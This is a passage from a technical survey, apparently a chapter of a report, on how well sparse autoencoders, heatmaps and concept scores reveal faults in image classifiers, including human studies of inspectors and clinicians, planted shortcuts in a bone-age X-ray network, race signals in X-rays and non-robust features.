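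Real autoencoders are large. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used one with 49,152 entries for a layer of CLIP's image encoder and trained a classifier to predict from those entries whether CLIP had labelled an image wrongly. On ImageNet photographs, some of them corrupted or attacked, the classifier distinguished correct answers from three kinds of error with 73.0% accuracy using the 300 most active entries for each image, and 72.1% using all the entries. Such a classifier can work even if every human label for the entries is wrong, because it uses only the entries' values.

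### Automatic scores that disagree

Human tests are too expensive for lists of this length. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore developed automatic substitutes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, presents measures of how clear or mixed a unit's example images are, and compares these measures with people's judgements.

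Another approach, first used with language models, scores the label itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes three steps: a model writes a description of an entry from examples of its activity, a model uses that description to predict the entry's activity on other examples, and software averages the accuracy of these predictions over many entries.

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to images. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. One of Google's Gemma language models read the captions for five images that strongly activated an entry, and proposed a label for it. The language model then used the label to predict the entry's activity in each square of ten other images, five of which were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

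The researchers applied this score and six common measures to 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three image encoders and three photograph collections. The autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in the internal values, but their average label scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Of the 21 pairs of measures, three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations were in the opposite direction to what autoencoder theory predicts. For example, designs with fewer active entries tended to contain more directions that were nearly identical. The label score did not correlate strongly with any other measure.

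Even the three strong correlations may provide little evidence, because they largely reflect differences between the three designs. The share of active entries was close to 50% in one design, 20% in another and 0.8% in the third, regardless of the encoder or collection.

Some measures gave conflicting results on whether the autoencoder helped. For bird photographs and the last layer of the encoder DINO, the autoencoder's entries had a higher label score than the original units (0.35 against 0.28), but the original units scored better on a measure of how similar the activating images are (0.060 against 0.050).

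The evidence that the label score matches human judgement is thin. Chiaburu and colleagues surveyed 21 people, of whom 16 gave usable answers, about two entries that responded to tree branches and to water. Across 14 images, people's scores and the language model's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). Most participants named the branches and the water correctly but found it much harder to predict how active the entry would be in each square. A low label score may also reflect a poor caption, since captions lose visual detail. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, in tests on text, shortcuts in the public evaluation data could also inflate automatic scores.

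### Comparing with random features

A useful score should be much higher for a trained autoencoder than for a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models, using a check similar to the randomisation tests for heatmaps. One baseline, whose directions started at random and could move only slightly during training, scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

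The baseline also did as well as the trained autoencoder in an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). In this test, software changes selected entries so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. There are tens of thousands of entries, so some combination may produce the desired edit even if no single entry represents a country.

The "random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves room for some learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as proof that autoencoders learn nothing.

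Klotz and colleagues ran a comparable check on vision models. They used bird photographs for which people had recorded attributes such as the pattern on the breast, and matched each attribute with the entries whose activity best followed it. An image generator then edited photographs so that a single attribute changed, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and the researchers checked the results. If an entry represents spots, it should switch on after the edit, and an entry for solid colour should switch off. Their score is

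Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

where Δ is the average change in whether the matched entries are active. Suppose that in 100 pairs of images the "spotted" entries switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" entries switch off 50 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a possible 2.

This score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activity. The measured similarity among the images that activate an entry barely changed, and another common measure was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

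Matching and editing sometimes gave different results. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged a Top-K autoencoder for the bird images, its entries matched the recorded attributes better, up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. An entry can match "spotted breast" across a collection because spotted birds tend to share a background or body shape. Such an entry will not respond when only the spots change. People must name the attribute before the test, so it cannot validate an entry for a feature that nobody recorded.

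### Turning a feature up or down

Klotz and colleagues changed the image and observed the entry. In November 2026 Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed the entry and observed the image. They multiplied the activity of entry k by a factor γ and added only the resulting difference to the model's internal values:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) zₖdₖ

Setting γ to 0 removes the entry's contribution, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Adding only the difference keeps the autoencoder's other errors out of the result. A separate network then turned the altered values back into a picture. In one case, the photographs that activated an entry most and least suggested that it might represent pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the entry turned the tail white, which favoured the pale-feather interpretation.

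To measure the benefit, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 entries and asked GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new photographs activated each entry more. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only strongly activating examples. Adding weakly activating examples raised this to 73.0%, and adding the altered pictures raised it to 74.8%. Across eight combinations of encoder and collection, the altered pictures raised accuracy in seven, by at most 1.8 points, and slightly lowered it in the other. The weakly activating examples helped more and are much easier to produce. The judge was an AI model, so the experiment does not show whether people would benefit.

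Control over the entries was also imperfect. When the researchers fed the altered pictures back into the encoder, entries for small regions of the image moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. Entries for the whole image, which the researchers changed through combinations of regional entries, did so 87% of the time. The autoencoder or the network that generates the pictures could be at fault.

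### From a label to a tested claim

A label for an internal feature is a hypothesis until switching that feature off or on changes the model's output as predicted. Chatzoudis and colleagues applied this kind of test to whole layers. They estimated how much each of the 12 layers in a CLIP image encoder contributed to its final internal values, then removed some of those contributions. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers largely preserved the model's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially.

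Suppose software labels entry k of an autoencoder for the bone-age network "hospital tag". An investigator can remove the entry's contribution by subtracting zₖdₖ from h. If h is the input to the last layer, the score of class j changes by −zₖ(wⱼ · dₖ), where wⱼ is the list of weights for that class. If zₖ is 4 and wⱼ · dₖ is 1.5 for pre-puberty and 0 for the other classes, the pre-puberty score falls by 6, which divides the odds of pre-puberty by about 400. If wⱼ · dₖ were the same for all five classes, the network would be encoding the tag without using it.

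The investigator should choose the entry and write down her predictions before running the test, because a search through thousands of entries will eventually find one that has the desired effect. She might predict that pasting a tag into an X-ray will activate the entry but pasting in a neutral patch will not. Switching the entry off should restore the correct class for tagged X-rays of older children, and switching it on should make the network classify untagged ones as pre-puberty. As a control, she should make changes of the same size along random directions, which should have neither effect. She should also keep the entry within the range of values it takes on real X-rays, since a larger value could disrupt the network in ways that no image would.

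If switching the entry off has no effect, the network may still rely on the tag. The autoencoder may have split the tag across several entries, or part of the tag's influence may lie in activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Whatever the result, the investigator should also paste the tag into X-rays and measure the spurious score, which does not depend on how the autoencoder divides the network's activity.

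## How well people detect faults when they inspect explanations

Pasting a tag into an X-ray exposes the fault in the bone-age network only if someone thinks to try it. Heatmaps and concept scores are meant to help people think of such tests, so their value for a safety check depends on whether people notice the fault when they look at them. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a network, showing people the explanations, and counting how many find the fault.

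Adebayo and colleagues did this with the bone-age network and two others, one that graded arthritis in knee X-rays and one that named ten breeds of dog. They planted the hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blur over the background, with each cue marking a single class. They tested four kinds of heatmap, TCAV concept scores, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

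### Heatmaps of faulty and sound networks

They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they count 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the bone-age networks and the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Desirable result | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
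|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map marking only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Sound and faulty networks, both on tagged X-rays | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound and faulty networks, both on untagged X-rays | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

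If an inspector has X-rays that contain the tag, the map will usually highlight it when the network relies on it, but also tends to highlight it when the network ignores it. For the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one. For the dog networks, the similarity was higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment later gave a similar result.

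The comparison on untagged X-rays represents the situation of an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and has no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the fault in this case. The figures are less clear-cut, because a similarity of 0.37 means the two networks' maps did differ. However, an inspector normally has only one network and no sound one to compare it with, and two sound networks trained from different starting points might differ as much. A map of an untagged X-ray also has no tag to highlight.

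The blur was harder to find even on images that contained it. The similarity between the faulty network's map and the ideal one was only 0.13 to 0.21.

### Concept scores and influential training images

For TCAV, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that matter for bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues also supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores revealed the faulty networks' reliance on it, but they did not reveal reliance on the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

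Ranking training images by influence could make a faulty network look better than a sound one. A common check is to measure what share of the most influential training images belong to the same class as the image being explained. That share rose when there was a planted cue. For a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, the faulty network drew on other tagged pre-puberty X-rays, so an inspector who checked only the classes would be wrongly reassured.

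They also tried a method that cuts images into segments and proposes the segments as concepts, so that nobody has to think of the tag. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy a model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Fifty-one of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The team warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

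| Shown to participants | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious. Among participants who had no warning, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and each difference from the predictions-only group was statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the faulty model. The influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, which suggests that they made people doubt the models generally rather than helping them detect the fault. The median fell below 3 only in the group that had both a warning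 and TCAV scores.

A one-point difference between medians on a five-point scale is a coarse measure. Participants who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except as noise. The participants were also judging dog breeds, and most did not build or audit models for a living. The study is good evidence that explanations do not reliably lead such people to reject a faulty model, but it gives only a rough idea of how much explanations help.

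### Spotting wrong predictions and predicting the model

Other experiments measured simpler skills. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One group's heatmap came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

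| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation, a map of the pixels that best support the label | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The similar images helped people more than Grad-CAM did on ImageNet but made them less accurate on dog breeds, which most lay people know little about. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images in the pool, many of which the researchers had altered to cause errors. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group judging dogs.

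Heatmaps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs. With results weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, the best heatmap group was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the label and confidence and 80.8% for a rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold. But the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier gave a similar benefit, so much of the gain may have come from directing people's attention to the object.

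*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence in favour of inspection. The researchers recruited 1,150 people to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. While studying, some saw heatmaps, some saw none, and a control group saw sham heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas regardless of the classifier.

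One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People predicted its output correctly 56–66% of the time without heatmaps, 78–86% with Grad-CAM and 53–61% with the sham maps. People can therefore learn about a shortcut from a heatmap when the cue is large, easy to recognise and present in the images they study. None of the methods helped with a third set of images, taken from ImageNet. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 53–54% of the time, compared with 59–62% for those without heatmaps. Scores for how faithfully a method describes the classifier did not predict whether the method would help people.

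### Clinicians with heatmaps

Most trials with clinicians test whether they notice a wrong diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether a model is fit for use. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing both, because it included deliberately biased models. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change in percentage points when they saw a model's predictions.

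| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a slight harm. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, and some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis.

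*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites this trial to argue that verification is a more reliable basis for trust than explanation. Heatmaps failed to correct most of the loss in accuracy, but the trial does not show that they caused any of it, since accuracy fell further without them.

Results for ordinary models are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a more favourable trial by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points over predictions alone. With heatmaps, the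 radiologists were more likely to follow the model's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones.

The paper accepts that heatmaps may not reliably reveal shortcuts, but a heatmap can still help a radiologist judge a single finding. If it highlights a harmless shadow, the radiologist can reject that finding without learning what the model relies on elsewhere.

Clinicians do not always trust heatmaps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists marked the relevant areas on scans of patients with a muscle disease. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heatmaps' agreement with these markings ranged from 0.05 to 0.41, while the radiologists' agreement with reference outlines ranged from 0.47 to 0.97. The radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, and five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model. Their distrust may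 have been justified, but the low agreement could be due to a fault in either the network or the heatmaps.

### Explanations written by AI

An AI system can also explain a prediction in sentences. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared such written explanations with heatmaps. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each saw 80 chest X-rays with a suggested finding that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both the heatmap and the text.

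The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases. But when the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less than those who saw both. The text was most misleading when it described the X-ray fairly accurately but supported a wrong finding. In those cases, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

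The participants nevertheless liked the text explanations best. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier had produced all the suggestions. A developer who chose explanations by user preference would have picked the type that led to the most errors when the advice was wrong.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss and Schmitt, November 2026) reported that adding AI-written captions to visual explanations raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points, on five-point scales. Both ratings are self-reported, and Kayser and colleagues' results show that such ratings can be a poor guide to accuracy.

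*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians relied on a language model when answering medical questions. With its help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't.

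We can measure how well the physicians told good advice from bad by adding the rate at which they accepted good advice to the rate at which they rejected bad advice. Someone who accepted advice at random would score 100, whatever share they accepted. The physicians scored 126 without a citation and 112 with one, so they accepted more advice when it had a citation but were slightly worse at telling good from bad. Other differences between the answers with and without citations may explain part of this.

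*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but not necessarily how well they tell right advice from wrong. In skin-diagnosis experiments it describes, AI-written explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. However, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, found that explanations improved performance when 4,302 lay people classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal. That task involved no images, and lay people can check an explanation against a text more easily than against an X-ray.

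### Why inspectors miss faults

The simplest reason people miss faults is that they don't know what to look for. In the bone-age study, every method that detected the hospital tag did so only after someone had supplied tagged images or named the tag as a concept. An inspector who doesn't know that models can use hospital tags as a shortcut may dismiss a bright corner in a heatmap as noise, especially if she has seen many noisy maps.

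People also mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, published in 2026, a radiologist said that heatmaps boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". But the randomisation tests showed that some methods produce much the same heatmap for an untrained network as for a trained one.

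People who defer to a machine can miss what they would otherwise see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 40 main suggestions wrong on purpose. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

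| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish trust. Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

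Warnings about uncertainty may not be enough to stop people from deferring to a model. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw the model's uncertainty score, yet agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that half of 33 physicians trusted false AI diagnoses that came with explanations.

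Unlike these readers, an inspector of a whole model has the job of doubting it. But she often receives the model from a developer who says that it works, along with a high test score, and the developer's claim and the score could both have a similar effect on her.

Fatigue is a plausible fourth cause, although these trials were designed more to limit it than to measure it. Kayser and colleagues imposed three-minute breaks after every 20 X-rays and promised double pay to the best fifth of participants. Someone reviewing hundreds of heatmaps on an ordinary working day may do worse. The effort required to check an output also matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to machines more when the output is more complex to check.

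### How many heatmaps an inspector has to see

Even a perfect inspector can miss a shortcut that acts on few images. If it acts on a share q of the images and she inspects n at random, the chance that she sees at least one case is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, 50 heatmaps include a case with a probability of only 39%, and it takes 300 to reach 95%. If she recognises a share r of the cases she sees, the chance of detection becomes

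1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ

An inspector who recognises half of the heatmaps that show the shortcut has a 22% chance of finding it by inspecting 50 heatmaps, and needs to inspect about 600 for a 95% chance. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took an average of 39.6 seconds per X-ray with a heatmap. At that speed, inspecting 600 would take 6.6 hours, not counting breaks.

The second formula assumes that each case gives her a fresh chance to recognise the fault. If she misses it because she doesn't know that hospital tags matter, she will miss it every time, and the formula will be too optimistic. Suppose that half of all inspectors always recognise a tag as suspicious and the other half never do. The formula gives a 78% chance of detection after 300 heatmaps, but the true figure for a randomly chosen inspector is half of 95%, or about 48%. Showing her more heatmaps can't raise this above 50%,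 but telling her about tags could.

Choosing the images deliberately helps more than increasing their number. If the investigator suspects the tag, she can paste it into every X-ray in the sample, which raises q from 1% to 100%.

### When inspection works, and how to test the inspectors

Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that inspection works best when the cue is visible, the inspector knows about it beforehand, and the images contain it. The explanation must also be for the class that the cue predicts, so a heatmap for late puberty might not highlight a tag that signals pre-puberty. Even under these conditions, participants in the deployment study rejected the faulty model only when they had TCAV scores.

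An organisation that relies on inspection should measure how well its own inspectors detect faults. Casper and colleagues ran a large test of this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 faults in an image classifier. Each fault made the classifier give a wrong label when a certain trigger appeared, such as a small sticker, a style of picture or an ordinary object like a fork. They showed 1,000 people pictures from nine tools meant to reveal the triggers and asked them to choose the right trigger from eight options. None of the tools worked reliably for the style triggers.

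*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this benchmark, gives its success rate as 49%. Guessing would score 12.5%. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it about 42% of the time. A real inspector has a harder task because she has no list of options that includes the answer.

A protocol for the bone-age network could work as follows.

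1. A colleague who will not take part in the inspection trains 40 networks on the same X-rays, 20 with planted cues and 20 without. The cues vary in type, size and frequency, and she confirms each network's status with the spurious score.
2. She gives all the networks code names and includes the real one among them, so that the inspectors don't know which verdict counts.
3. The inspectors write down which features the network should use before they see any explanations. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a trial in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface did something similar.
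4. For each network, they record whether they would approve it and name any cue they suspect. A rejection counts as a detection only if they name the right cue.
5. Another group inspects the same networks with sham heatmaps, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment, to show how much the real ones contribute.
6. Sessions are short and include some cases with obvious answers. Nguyen and colleagues used 10 such cases in every 40 and excluded people who failed too many of them.
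7. One group of inspectors receives a list of possible cues and another does not, and the organisation reports their results separately.

The instructions given to participants can give away much of the answer. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, the instructions explain shortcut learning, describe a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and ask people to mark irrelevant concepts. A test like this measures how well people find faults when they know that faults are likely, which may overstate how well they do in a routine review.

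If inspectors detect 16 of 20 planted faults and wrongly reject 4 of 20 sound networks, their detection rate is 80%, but with so few networks the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. To show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of such faults, they would have to detect 29 out of 29. If one in ten networks submitted for review is faulty, the inspectors would correctly reject 8 and mistakenly reject 18 of every 100 submitted. They should therefore check each rejection by editing the suspected cue and measuring the effect.

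Detection rates measured with planted faults apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones. An inspector who finds every planted tag and stripe may still miss a blurred background, so the planted set should include both subtle and obvious cues, with a separate detection rate for each type.

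## Visual signals that people cannot see or name

Some perception models respond to signals that people can't see or describe even when they know the signal exists, so a perfectly attentive inspector would still miss them. By contrast, an inspector who overlooks a hospital tag will see it once a colleague points to it, and the blurred background was visible to anyone who knew about it, although most explanations failed to expose it.

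### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a measure of ancestry. On chest X-rays from three US collections, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for held-out patients and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections. On hand X-rays, the kind of image the bone-age network receives, the AUC was about 0.87, although that collection had only 691 patients.

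Radiologists generally consider it impossible to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya and colleagues did not test any radiologists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists with over ten years of experience to judge the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did only marginally better than guessing at race. A simple classifier that used the internal values of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice, so people might still be able to learn some of the signal.

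Gichoya and colleagues checked whether familiar differences between patients could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size combined reached about 0.65. A network trained on a collection with equal disease distributions reached only 0.75, which suggests a larger role for disease, although a smaller training set could also have caused that drop.

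They then degraded the images with filters. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images performed well until the blur became obvious. Networks trained on high-pass images still performed well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

The next table gives results from other tests on one of the chest X-ray collections. The results for removing or keeping a ninth of the image come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same study.

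| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Brightest pixels, such as bone, dimmed | 0.96 |
| Any one ninth of the image removed | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | 0.60–0.88 |
| Noise added to the test images | 0.74–0.80 |
| Test images blurred | 0.64–0.72 |

The researchers altered only the test images, so the networks had never encountered this noise or blur in training. The low figures for these changes could therefore occur even if the signal survived. The results for removed parts need similar care, because the remaining regions may carry the same information.

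### What later studies revised

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how hospitals take X-rays could explain their results, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. Later studies give these differences a larger role. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that technical settings affect race prediction, partly because of biases in the original clinical datasets. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a tool that puts differences between sets of X-rays into words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. Hospitals may share habits in how they take X-rays, such as which patients they X-ray lying down, so networks that work at other hospitals could still be relying on the effects of those habits.

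Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found a much weaker signal in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained at Stanford predicted race at a second hospital with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers varied the share of men among white and non-white patients in the training data to see how another characteristic could produce such a result. As the sex imbalance between the two groups grew, the AUC for race rose towards 0.85, about the same as the networks' AUC for sex. A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it mostly recognises another characteristic that differs between the racial groups in that dataset.

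These networks were trained to predict race, so they don't show whether a network trained to diagnose disease also uses race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from a disease network's internal values, and it reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, ran a similar test on a network trained with one frontal X-ray per patient, varied copies of the images and other precautions against bias, and the AUC was only 0.64. The amount of information about race in a disease network thus seems to depend heavily on how developers train it.

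Some evidence suggests that this information matters. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks. Those that encoded more about a patient's age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For networks detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71. This correlation does not show that the encoding caused the errors, because a third factor, such as how closely a network fits its training data, could increase both.

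In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups within either hospital. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. This can happen when one group's scores are higher overall. If every score in a group rises by 0.1, the ranking within that group, and so its AUC, stays the same, but more patients without the finding score above a fixed threshold.

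The pattern also appeared when the image-processing part of the model had random weights, so it does not depend on anything that part learned. Differences in disease rates, age or scanner settings could shift a group's scores. The unequal errors are well documented, but it is still uncertain how much networks' use of race itself contributes to them.

### Predictive patterns that look like noise

Photographs can contain hidden signals too. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied features that predict an image's label but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for image x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of

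min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

is also positive, where δ is any change too small for a person to notice. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Researchers tested whether networks learn features that people cannot see or name by altering the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new label at random, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and adjusted the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it that way. They then gave the photograph the new label. The cat still looked like a cat to a person, so the altered set appeared to be mislabelled.

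A new network trained only on this collection classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animal would have been consistently wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which means the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

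Later work narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for some of the accuracy in the random version, though not in the harder one. Preetum Nakkiran made small changes to images that fooled a network but were of no use for training a new one, so not every such change depends on a real pattern in the data. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of images. Some of these features may therefore be specific to ordinary classifier training.

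Brandon Carter and colleagues found a related effect in 2021. They removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images step by step, keeping those that best supported the network's prediction and leaving their values unchanged. Networks often remained at least 90% confident with only 5% of the pixels, or about 51 out of 1,024. People who saw only these scattered pixels named the right class about a fifth of the time. New networks trained only on such pixels did almost as well on pixels kept from held-out images as networks trained on full photographs.

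The last result may overstate how much class information the dots contain. A trained network had selected them, so their positions could reveal its prediction even if their colours did not. The experiment shows that a network can be highly confident about an image containing nothing a person would recognise as an object, but it doesn't show that a network ignores the other 95% of a complete image.

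### Harmful, informative or harmless

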